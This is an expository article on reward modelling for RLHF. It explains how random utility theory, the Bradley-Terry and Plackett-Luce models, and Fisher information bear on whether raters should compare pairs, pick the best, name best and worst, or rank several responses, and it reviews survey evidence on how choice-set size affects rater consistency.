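# Multi-option choice tasks and pairwise comparisons for learning raters' utilities in reward modelling

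## Reward models, raters and the random-utility assumption

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people prefer that response. It learns from the judgements of people called raters. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer a language model towards good answers when nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

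Usually a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The rater could instead pick the best of four responses, name the best and the worst, or rank all four. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have studied questions like these for decades, mostly on subjects other than text, such as commuting and medical treatment. The standard reward-model formula is a special case of their theory of choice, so what they know about where the theory fails, and about how much effort each kind of question takes, is relevant to reward modelling.

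### From a judgement to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the pipeline in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from people and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The middle step relies on comparisons because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not write themselves. However, a comparison measures only relative quality. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winning response is only better than the alternatives on screen, and every response on screen may be wrong. Some interfaces also let raters record how much better the winner is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this, but the developers still reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training.

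The Bradley-Terry model connects those wins and losses to scores. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A response with twice the strength of its rival therefore wins two times in three. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

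where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. In a reward model, r comes from a language model with a small extra layer on top. That layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the weights under which the raters' actual answers are most probable. For one answer the quantity to minimise is

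loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model had given the rejected response. The scores therefore move most when that probability was high and hardly at all when it was near zero.

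If raters compare responses A and B 100 times and favour A in 73 of them, the likelihood peaks when A's score exceeds B's by log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. No rater said how much better A is, so the fit infers the size of the gap from how often raters chose B. If all 100 answers had favoured A, the likelihood would keep rising however large the gap became. (A real dataset need not contain repeated answers on any pair, because the network scores every response with the same weights and so pools evidence from similar cases.) The scores therefore depend on an assumption about why people sometimes choose the worse response.

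### Utility plus an error

The assumption goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 was looking for laws of perception. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field by the economist who did most to bring it into economics, presents Thurstone's proposal as a random utility model. Each option i has a utility

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i),

where V is the systematic utility, the part that stays put, and ε is a random error. The chooser takes the option with the highest sum. V is what a reward model's r tries to estimate. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution, which yields the probit model.

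R. Duncan Luce derived a different formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. He started from an axiom about the choice probabilities themselves, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set (the options that appear together in one question). It follows that each option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that every model of Luce's kind can be derived from some random utility model, and McFadden later identified the errors this requires. They must be independent draws from one extreme-value distribution, for which the chance of an error below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Most authors now call this the Gumbel distribution, though McFadden calls it Weibull in his survey.

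The derivation is short. Suppose option i has drawn the error t. It wins if every rival j has an error below V(i) − V(j) + t, and because the errors are independent, the chance of that is a product of Gumbel terms. Multiply the product by the density of t itself, and the exponents collect into

exp(−t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)), with S = Σ exp(V(j) − V(i)),

where the sum runs over every option in the set, i included. Integrating over all values of t gives 1/S, which is the same as

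P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)).

This is the multinomial logit, and it holds for a choice set of any size. With two options it reduces to Bradley-Terry, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, as Rodríguez points out in his lecture notes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) makes the same link for language models, with the prompt as the situation and the responses as the options. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses the general formula to train language models on choices from larger sets.

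If two responses have utilities V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0, the logit model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Adding a third response with V(C) = 0 changes the probabilities to 58% for A and 21% each for B and C, but the odds of A against B remain 2.7 to 1, as IIA requires. The example also satisfies regularity, a weaker condition under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Every random utility model implies regularity, because a new option can displace an existing option as the favourite but cannot make an existing option win where it would have lost. IIA is specific to the logit, and raters may violate either property when the other responses on screen affect how they judge A and B.

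Random utility can also be described without a formula for the errors, as Block and Marschak did. Each time a rater answers, they draw a complete order of the responses from a fixed probability distribution over orders, and answer according to it. Three responses allow six orders, so the whole model is a set of six probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, count transitivity among the assumptions of Bradley-Terry and say that people violate it in practice. Stable majorities that form a cycle would contradict Bradley-Terry, which gives each response one number, but random utility allows them. If a third of the answers follow the order A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every answer follows a consistent order.

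Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, makes a broader criticism. He argues that essentially none of the axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, shift with framing and can be intransitive. Some of this doesn't apply to the random utility model, which doesn't cover gambles and so doesn't need the theorem's axioms about them. Drift and framing are still problems for the model, because it assumes that V, or the probability distribution over preference orders, stays the same from one question to the next.

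The model also doesn't specify whether the errors vary within a person or between people. McFadden observes that one person who draws a new utility function at every question is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but differing utilities from which the researcher samples people at random. Some papers on RLHF adopt the second reading. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), for example, treats the error as a private utility that differs from person to person.

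The two readings are much the same for a transport planner, who only needs to predict the share of travellers who will take the train. McFadden's best-known test was a forecast of this kind. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, his team surveyed travellers and predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. In 1975 it carried 6.2%, against an official forecast of about 15%. He later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. An accurate total can therefore hide errors that cancel out. A reward modeller has more reason than the planner to care whether the randomness is within raters or between them. Asking the same rater again will average out randomness within that rater but not differences between raters, which make the V that the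 model learns a compromise among people who disagree.

### Why a small gap and a noisy rater look alike

Raters' choices do not determine the level or scale of their utility. The level is undetermined because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. We therefore cannot tell from choice data alone whether the best answer to a recipe question has higher utility than the best answer to a legal one. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood has no unique best reward function until someone fixes the reward of one reference response.

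Scale needs more care. Errors can be large or small, and a factor μ in front of the utilities expresses this:

P(A over B) = σ(μ · (V(A) − V(B))).

Each Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 at scale 1 and about 2.6 at scale 0.5. The formula depends only on the product of the scale and the utility gap.

| Utility gap V(A) − V(B) | Scale μ | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|
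| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% |

A rater who picks A 62% of the time may see a clear difference between the options and answer carelessly, or see half that difference and answer carefully. Neither more answers nor a larger choice set can distinguish these cases, because the multinomial logit multiplies every utility V by the same scale μ. Doubling all the utilities and halving μ leaves every choice probability unchanged. The usual remedy is to set μ to 1. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a parameter the data do not identify still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

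In the literature on language models, Tang and Feng state the general position that choices determine rewards up to an additive shift and a positive multiplier. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward scale-free because only differences count, but that reason applies to the reward's level, not its scale. Zeng and colleagues get a unique reward from one reference response because they assume standard Gumbel errors, which sets the scale to 1 by convention.

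The ratio of two utility gaps is the same at every scale, so a dataset can still show that A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C. Comparing two kinds of question can also reveal their relative scale. Suppose that pair questions imply a gap of 1 between A and B, while pick-one questions imply 0.5. If V is the same in both, raters answer the pick-one questions at half the scale. We can partly check the assumption that V is the same by comparing the gaps among several responses. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, extra noise is the natural explanation, but if some shrink and others grow, the utilities themselves have changed.

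Scale also varies within a dataset. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* (Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues, 2016) shows that when scale differs between respondents, the estimates confound each respondent's scale with their preferences. Learning and fatigue can also change a person's scale from one question to the next.

Only some of these problems harm the finished language model. Under the usual RLHF objective, the best tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward score and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway. A scale that varies between prompts is harder to correct. Suppose the true gap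 between the better and the worse response is 1 on both recipes and legal questions, but raters work at scale 1 on recipes and 0.5 on law. The reward model then learns gaps of 1 and 0.5. With β at 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 on recipes and by 2.7 on law. The language model therefore improves less on law, where raters found judging harder, even though the better response was worth just as much there.

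### Four kinds of question

Suppose a user asks, "How do I stop pasta from sticking?" and a language model produces four replies.

- A: "Use plenty of water and stir for the first two minutes."
- B: "Stir it now and then."
- C: "Add a spoonful of oil to the water."
- D: "Pasta always sticks."

| Format | What the rater sees and does | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pair question | Sees two replies, here A and C, and says which is better | A |
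| Pick-one question | Sees three or more replies and names the best | A |
| Best-worst question | Sees three or more replies and names the best and the worst | Best A, worst D |
| Ranking question | Sees several replies and puts all of them in order | A, B, C, D |

Under the random-utility assumption, a single random draw of a preference order could answer any of these tasks. A rater who draws the order A, B, C, D reports a different part of it in each choice task and all of it in a ranking. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a ranking as a product of logit probabilities, one for each successive choice of the best remaining reply.

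None of the four uses ratings out of five. Mühlbacher and colleagues argue against such ratings because respondents who face no trade-off tend to call everything important, and because a difference of ten points can mean a lot to one person and little to another. In a choice task, respondents only judge which options are better or worse. This makes answers from different people easier to compare, but it also means that the size of a utility gap has to be inferred from the pattern of inconsistency in their choices.

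Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, concerns what goes into the choice set and can be used with any of the formats above. The researcher describes each option by a few attributes, varies their levels systematically, and estimates a utility for each level, called its part-worth. V is then the sum of the part-worths. For the pasta question, one could write replies with and without a reason, in one sentence or three, in a friendly or a flat tone, and estimate how much brevity raters would give up to get a reason. These trade-offs are ratios, so they do not depend on the scale. An ordinary reward model has no named attributes. It combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into one number, as Lambert complains in his lecture, and one cannot tell from the raters' answers alone which of them earned the score.

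### What "reliable" means

People who compare question formats often ask which is the most reliable, and the word covers at least three different properties.

The precision of the estimates is how far the estimated utilities would move if one collected a fresh set of answers of the same size. With 100 independent answers to a pair question, a true gap of 1 and a scale of 1, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23. Halving the scale makes the answers noisier and centres the estimated gap on 0.5, but the standard error barely changes, at 0.21. It then takes about 3.3 times as many answers to be equally sure which option is better. Noisy raters therefore show up in a reward model mainly as small gaps, and may not noticeably widen the error bars.

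Consistency on repetition is whether a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The random utility model does not require this consistency to be perfect. A rater who picks A 73% of the time, with a fresh error at each asking, repeats their first answer 61% of the time. A rater who picks A 62% of the time repeats it 53% of the time. But if the 73% describes a panel in which each person has a fixed view, every rater repeats their answer every time and the panel still splits 73 to 27. Repeated questions can therefore distinguish random variation in each rater's answers from fixed differences between raters, which a single round of answers cannot do.

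The last property is success in predicting choices made in another format. For example, utilities fitted to rankings might be tested on whether they predict which of two responses raters pick when they see only those two. Developers want this kind of reliability most, since they apply a reward model to responses and sets of responses that no rater has seen. The other two properties cannot guarantee it. A tired rater who orders the lower places of every ranking by length will be highly consistent and will produce tight estimates, but those estimates will mispredict the same rater's choice between two mediocre answers when there are only two to read.

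## How much each kind of answer reveals if the model is right

If raters follow the random utility model with Gumbel errors, researchers can calculate, before collecting any answers, how precisely each kind of question would let them estimate the utilities. The calculation shows how much more a richer answer reveals than a pairwise choice under these assumptions, and therefore how much noisier it can be before pair questions become the better use of a rater's time. It cannot test whether raters follow the model.

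### A ranking as a series of choices

The calculation needs a probability for every possible answer. The logit formula supplies it for pair and pick-one questions, and the Plackett-Luce product for rankings. Writing w for exp(V), the order A, B, C, D has probability

P(A, B, C, D) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D)).

With four equal utilities, each of the 24 possible orders has a probability of 4.2%. If V(A) is 1 and the others are 0, the probability of the order A, B, C, D rises to 0.475 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 7.9%. To train on a ranking, developers minimise the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum of three pick-one losses.

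Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, describe a construction that explains why a single ranking of four options behaves like three separate choices. It replaces each utility U with exp(−U). If U has a Gumbel error, exp(−U) behaves like an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean exp(−V), and the highest utility becomes the shortest wait. Exponential waits are memoryless, meaning that the time remaining does not depend on the time already elapsed. So once A has finished first, the waits for B, C and D effectively start again, and which of them finishes next follows the logit formula for three options.

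### Counting the information

A rater's answer is good evidence about a utility if the answer's log probability changes a lot when we move that utility slightly. Fisher information is the average square of this rate of change. *Minimum sample size determination for coefficients in DCEs*, a guide to planning discrete-choice experiments, explains that in large samples the inverse of the Fisher information gives the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimates.

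For a logit choice the rate of change is simple. With respect to V(j), it is 1 − P(j) if the rater chose j and −P(j) if the rater chose something else. The average square is P(j)(1 − P(j)), and adding this up over all the options gives

information = 1 − Σ P(j)².

With m equally good options every P(j) is 1/m, so the information is 1 − 1/m. (The sum over options is a fair summary in this case, because if all utilities are equal and every response appears equally often, all gaps get the same precision, and that precision is proportional to the sum.)

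A pair question therefore gives 1/2, and a pick-one question with four responses gives 3/4. Ranking four responses consists of choosing among four, then three, then two, which gives 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92. For a best-worst question, the usual model assumes the rater chooses the best of four and then the worst of the remaining three, with the signs of the utilities reversed for the second choice, which gives 3/4 + 2/3 = 1.42.

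The richer questions also take more reading, so the table below divides the information from each answer by the number of responses read. It also gives the standard error of the gap between any two of four responses after raters have read 400 responses (200 pair questions spread over the six possible pairs, or 100 questions of any other kind). All the figures are calculated from the model with equal utilities, not measured from raters.

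| Question | Information per question | Information per response read | Standard error of a gap after 400 responses read | Scale, relative to pairs, at which it ties with pairs per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Pick-one of four | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| Best-worst of four | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Ranking of four | 1.92 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

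Pick-one questions with more than two responses reveal less per response read than pairs do. When a rater picks the best of four responses, the order of the other three remains unknown. Larger sets increase this disadvantage, because a pick-one question with m responses has a value of 1 − 1/m, which is always less than the value of two pair questions, at 1/2 each. The gap is smaller when the time spent reading the prompt is included. If the prompt takes as long to read as two responses, pick-one-of-four questions and pairs reveal the same amount per unit of reading time.

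Longer rankings give more information per response: 0.39 for three responses, 0.48 for four and 0.71 for ten. Hajek and colleagues prove a lower bound on estimation error that contains the same quantity, as the factor 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k for rankings of k items. The maximum is 1, the information one would get by observing the rater's momentary utilities directly, errors included, so a ranking of four recovers nearly half of it. Best-worst questions give the most information per response with three responses, where naming the best and the worst gives a full ranking. With seven or more responses, they give less per response than pairs.

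The figure of 1.42 depends on how the rater finds the worst response. If the rater draws one Plackett-Luce order and reports its first and last responses, the figure is 1.79, almost as high as for the full ranking. The difference arises because Gumbel errors have a long upper tail and a short lower one, so a mediocre response can easily come first by luck but a good one rarely comes last. We use the more cautious 1.42 below.

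### How much noise the richer answers can carry

Because the scale μ multiplies every utility, every rate of change gains a factor μ, and the information gains μ². Halving the scale of questions about equally good responses therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. (For a pair with a gap of 1 the increase was 3.3 rather than 4, because noisier answers to an unequal pair are also closer to fifty-fifty, which wins back a little information.)

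The last column of the table follows from this. Best-worst questions tie with pairs when 0.354 × μ² = 0.25, that is, when their scale is 84% of the pair scale. For rankings the threshold is 72%. At 90% of the pair scale, best-worst questions reveal about 15% more per response read than pairs, but at 80% they reveal 9% less. Rankings at 80% still reveal 23% more than pairs. Pick-one questions would tie with pairs only if raters were more consistent with four responses than with two.

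These thresholds assume that the scale drops by the same factor in every part of the answer. Raters may instead choose the best of four as carefully as they choose between two, and lose concentration only afterwards. In that case, a best-worst question breaks even if the scale for choosing the worst is only 61% of the pair scale, and a ranking breaks even if the scale for its lower places is 46%.

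All of these numbers fall when the utilities are unequal, because a predictable answer reveals little. When the utilities of two responses differ by 3, the better one wins 95% of the time, and the pair question gives 0.09 instead of 0.50. Suppose the four pasta replies have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A pair drawn at random from them gives 0.28 on average, a pick-one question 0.52, a best-worst question 0.98 and a ranking 1.29. Random pairs lose the largest share of their information, because half of them compare replies whose utilities differ by 2 or more. Per response read, the best-worst question now gives 1.7 times as much as a random pair, up from 1.4 times with equal utilities, and the ranking gives 2.3 times as much, up from 1.9.

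A developer who already knew roughly how good the replies were could pair only replies next to each other in quality, such as A with B, which would cut the two advantages to 1.2 and 1.6. How much information an answer gives depends on the utilities the study is meant to find, so planners of choice experiments have to start from a guess. *Minimum sample size determination for coefficients in DCEs* lists an initial guess of all the coefficients among the inputs to a sample-size calculation.

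### Why six implied pairs are not six answers

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise verdicts, such as A over B and B over D. Developers can feed these to the Bradley-Terry loss as if they came from six separate pair questions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If the responses are equally good, six independent answers would carry 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 units of information, but the ranking carries only 1.92.

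The surplus comes from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally good, and A has ranked above B. Two of the three orders that allow this also put A above C, so the chance that A beats C has risen from one half to two thirds. If B has also ranked above C, A must beat C, so that result adds no information.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that splitting rankings into pairs and using the full likelihood both converge on the true reward if raters follow Plackett-Luce, but that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. For four equal utilities, their variance formula gives a precision of 1.80 for the split pairs and 1.92 for the full likelihood, a loss of 6%. For rankings of ten, the loss is 13%. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a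 2026 robotics paper in which a vision-language model did the labelling, objects that splitting keeps the data but "discards the joint structure of the ranking". This is correct, but the loss is small for rankings of four.

Treating the six verdicts as independent causes a bigger problem with the error bars, which come out too small. The calculated precision is 3.0 but the actual precision is 1.80, so the true standard errors are 29% larger than the reported ones. Randomly splitting verdicts into training and test data has a similar flaw, because some test verdicts follow logically from training verdicts.

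Under Plackett-Luce, implied pairs that share no response, such as A versus B and C versus D, are independent. Hajek and colleagues use this to split a ranking into non-overlapping pairs, to which ordinary Bradley-Terry methods and their error bars apply. In a ranking of four, the two non-overlapping pairs carry 1.0, so almost half of the information is lost.

Partial rankings need more care. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that extracting every implied pair and weighting them all equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. This happens with best-worst answers if the rater reports the two ends of a Plackett-Luce order. An answer about four responses then implies five pairs, because the two middle responses go uncompared. When two responses rank next to each other, the one with higher utility is less likely than usual to be ahead, so leaving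 out the middle pair makes the fitted utility gap too large. With V(A) = 1 and the other three utilities at 0, A's fitted lead converges to 1.08 instead of 1. The bias disappears if the rater instead makes a separate logit choice of the worst, so the right way to split a best-worst answer into pairs depends on how the rater produced it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists usually ask how many questions a learner needs, ignoring constant factors. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, consider a learner that chooses which k of n items to show in each question. The learner must find an item whose chance of beating the best one is within ε of one half, and may fail with probability at most δ. If each answer names only the winner, the learner needs on the order of (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) questions, regardless of k.

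They found this surprising, and explain that a larger set tests more items at once, but each item faces more competition and is less likely to win. The information figures are consistent with this result. Going from two options to infinitely many only raises the information from 0.5 to 1, and a doubling does not show up in a theorem that ignores constant factors. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) extends the negative result to learners who want to rank all the items. Richer answers do help. Saha and Gopalan show that if the rater ranks the top m items in the set, the number of questions can fall by a factor of about m.

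For reward models, the natural setting is a reward that is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Zhu and colleagues work in this setting with rankings of K responses, which they call K-wise comparisons. Their error bound for the full likelihood grows in proportion to K², while their bound for rankings split into pairs has no such factor. They attribute the difference to a loose analysis, not to a real disadvantage of longer rankings or the full likelihood, because the full likelihood is more efficient in their large-sample result.

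Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that the later bounds for ranking feedback also get worse as K grows, and they prove a bound that improves with K. After T questions with K responses each, the expected shortfall in reward from following the learned model is at most of the order of d/√(TK), plus a term that vanishes faster. No method can do better than the order of d/(K√T).

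In the first of these results, T is the number of questions, so a rater who answers all of them reads N = TK responses. In terms of N the guarantee is d/√N, which doesn't depend on K. The theorem therefore shows that longer rankings reduce the number of questions needed, but not that they reduce the number of responses a rater has to read. The lower bound doesn't rule out a reduction in reading too. The information figures suggest that there is one, but that it is limited to a factor of four when the responses are about equally good, because information per response is 0.25 for pairs and cannot exceed 1 for longer rankings.

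The algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) compares each new item with a fixed reference item many times. To save questions, it puts several copies of both items into a single ranking question. Under Plackett-Luce every copy gets its own error, so disjoint pairs of copies give independent comparisons, and the number of questions falls by a factor roughly proportional to K. Wang, Liu and Jin doubt that this would work with people, because they think it improbable that one evaluator would independently rank K/2 copies of item A and item B. They suggest that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model".

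A rater who reads the same answer twice will form one opinion of it, so the second copy will reveal nothing more. Ordinary choice sets may have a milder form of this problem, because language models often produce several near-identical responses to one prompt. A rater who likes a certain turn of phrase, for example, will like it in each of them. Errors that the responses share cancel out when the rater compares them, whereas the Plackett-Luce calculation assumes that each response has its own independent error.

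How much an answer reveals depends on the distribution of the errors, even when they are independent. The values below are relative to one pair question. They come from the same calculation, but with normal errors, as in Thurstone's original model, and with the rater reporting parts of a single order.

| Question | Gumbel errors | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-one of four | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Best-worst of four | 3.6 | 3.3 |
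| Ranking of four | 3.8 | 3.6 |

A question with four responses takes twice as much reading as a pair, so it has to reveal more than twice as much to be worthwhile on that measure. Best-worst and ranking questions do so comfortably with either Gumbel or normal errors. Pick-one questions fall short with Gumbel errors and narrowly pass with normal ones, whose shorter upper tail makes it rarer for a response to win by luck. The case against pick-one questions, including the theorem that larger sets don't help, therefore depends on assuming Gumbel rather than normal errors, a choice most people would struggle to defend on psychological grounds. The case for best-worst and ranking questions is more robust, as long as the errors are independent.

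### Choosing which responses to show

Which responses raters compare can matter as much as the format. Hajek and colleagues represent items as points and draw a line between any two that some rater has ranked in the same question. If the points fall into two groups with no line between them, nobody can tell how the groups compare. If the points are well connected, the estimates are good. Randomly chosen sets connect them well, and Hajek and colleagues prove that no other way of assigning items can beat random assignment by more than a logarithmic factor. Their result treats every item as a separate unknown.

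A reward model is different because it learns features that many responses share, and random sets may rarely include an uncommon feature. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, give an example with many lists of answers, only one of which includes an answer with a certain feature. If the developer picks lists uniformly at random, raters will hardly ever see that feature, and the error grows with the number of lists. Their algorithm, Dope, computes how often to show each list. It describes a list by the feature differences between its answers, then chooses lists that together cover every direction in which answers can differ as well as possible, measured by the determinant of a matrix. The developer needs to show at most d(d+1)/2 lists, where d is the number of features, even if there are millions to choose from. Dope does this calculation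 before any rater answers, so the developer can send out all the questions at once, but it ignores how closely matched the answers are likely to be.

Dope chooses among ready-made lists. If the developer can combine any K of N responses, there can be far more candidates, so 100 responses allow 3.9 million sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) optimise the same kind of coverage over all possible sets, and keep the computation manageable by searching a random portion of them at each step.

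Lee and colleagues use the answers so far to choose each new set. In the version of their algorithm that splits rankings into pairs, a pair of responses scores highly if their predicted rewards are close and they differ in features about which the model is still uncertain. The algorithm starts with the best pair and adds responses one at a time, as long as the set's average score does not fall, so the final set may be smaller than the maximum size.

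A simulation with 100 possible responses and five features measured the shortfall in reward after 200 questions. With up to five responses per question and the full likelihood, the shortfall was 0.04 when the selection rule chose the responses and 0.08 when they were chosen at random. A method that showed only pairs had a shortfall of 0.14. Splitting the rankings into pairs did slightly better than using the full likelihood, because the selection rule for the full likelihood needs approximations that the pairwise rule does not. The theorem offers no guarantee after so few questions. Its faster-vanishing term contains a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and, taken literally, the term would need millions of questions to become negligible.

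The authors also ran tests on real text, with prompts from two public datasets and up to three responses per question. Choosing the sets lowered the shortfall from 0.29 to 0.22 on one dataset and from 0.21 to 0.17 on the other. An existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the "true" utilities and generated the rankings, so the results show that the selection rule works when the labeller is consistent with a single reward function, but not how well it would work with people. A rule that selects close contests gives human raters the hardest questions, and if their scale drops on such questions, some of the calculated gain is lost.

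Better questions also cannot make up for responses that rarely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used in the fit. They propose lowering each response's score according to how uncertain it is, so that a response with little data isn't chosen just because its score was overestimated by chance.

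## Whether raters answer less consistently when more options are shown

Questions that show more than two responses lose their advantage over pairs if showing more responses lowers scale enough. For example, a best-worst question about four responses does only as well as pairs if its scale is 84% of the pair scale. Survey researchers have measured how scale changes with the number of options, mostly using pick-one questions about travel, the environment and consumer goods.

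### Separating noise from changed preferences

Their main tool is the heteroscedastic logit. An ordinary logit has one scale for every question, whereas the heteroscedastic version lets the scale depend on features of the question:

P(i) = exp(μ(z) · V(i)) / Σ exp(μ(z) · V(j)), with μ(z) = exp(γ · z).

Here z is a feature of the question, such as its number of options, and γ measures how strongly that feature affects consistency. If γ is negative, answers get noisier as z rises. Adding a term in z² allows consistency to rise at first and then fall. Since choices reveal only relative scale, the researcher sets μ to 1 for one kind of question and assumes that V is the same for all kinds.

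Suppose commuters choose between routes that differ in time and cost. In pair questions, each extra minute lowers their fitted utility by 0.10 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.50, so they would pay $0.20 to save a minute, or $12 an hour. With five routes on screen, the two coefficients are 0.07 and 0.35. Both have shrunk by 30%, but willingness to pay is still $12 an hour, so a lower scale explains the whole change. If only the cost coefficient had shrunk, willingness to pay would have risen to about $17 an hour. A change of scale leaves willingness to pay the same, so the commuters would have to be giving cost less weight.

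Researchers can find out which of these has happened by fitting the answers twice, first with shared utilities and a separate scale for each format, and then with separate utilities as well. If the second fit is much better, noise isn't the whole explanation. Researchers who skip this step and assume constant error variance can draw unjustified conclusions about behaviour, as *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* warns. A reward model has no price attribute, but the ratio of two utility gaps can serve the same purpose as willingness to pay.

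The method works less well when people's preferences differ. Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, point out that a model in which every coefficient varies between people cannot separate differences in preference from differences in scale. They compare willingness to pay instead, because scale cancels out.

The estimated scale also depends on how the errors are distributed. If people's errors are normal and stay the same size however many options they see, a logit fitted to choices among nearly equal options will have a scale about 22% higher with four options than with two, and about 15% higher with five than with three. This is because normal errors lead people to choose a worse option by chance less often in large sets than Gumbel errors do. The answers are more informative than the logit model implies, even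 though people are no more careful.

Scale also differs from accuracy. If one option has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, people at scale 1 pick the best option 73% of the time when shown two options and 48% when shown four. *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2001) measures accuracy as the improvement over random choice divided by the largest possible improvement. In this example, accuracy is 46% with two options and 30% with four, even though the scale is the same. Developers should compare scales if they want to estimate utilities, and accuracy if they want to keep the winning responses as examples of good answers.

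### What happens when surveys add options

Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, ran the experiment that several later teams copied. People in Chile chose between travel options that differed in times and costs. The researchers varied the number of options, attributes, levels per attribute and questions per person, as well as the range of the levels. All five affected the error variance. According to the handbook chapter *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* (Bliemer and Rose, 2021), the number of attributes had the largest effect, followed by the number of options, and four options worked better than three or five.

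*Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) had already found a similar curve, with error variance falling and then rising as the number of options grew. One explanation for the initial fall is that a larger set is more likely to include something that suits the respondent. The same could happen with model responses if a set of four is more likely than a pair to contain one that is clearly right. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011) put the optimum a little higher, at five options, with six questions per survey.

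Other teams found little or no effect. Arentze and colleagues, cited by Bliemer and Rose, compared sets of two and three options and saw no difference in error variance. Conlon and colleagues used sets of three, four, five and seven products, with three or seven attributes each, and found that the size of the task had no significant effect on accuracy. They suggest that people try harder when they see that a question is bigger. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010), Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues repeated the Chilean test in the UK by giving different respondents designs of different complexity. Complexity mattered less than they expected, and some of the more complex designs had a higher scale.

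These results give little reason to think that consistency drops when a third or fourth option is added. The results for five options are mixed, and the shape of the errors could account for some of the improvement found in larger sets. The findings of no effect also call for caution because scale is hard to measure. Suppose two groups answer pair questions with a true gap of 1, one at scale 1 and the other at 0.84. Each group has to give about 1,500 answers before the expected difference between their fitted gaps is twice its standard error. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) similarly argue that existing tests for choice overload, in which larger choice sets leave people worse off, probably lack statistical power. With more powerful tests, they find strong evidence of overload in a new experiment.

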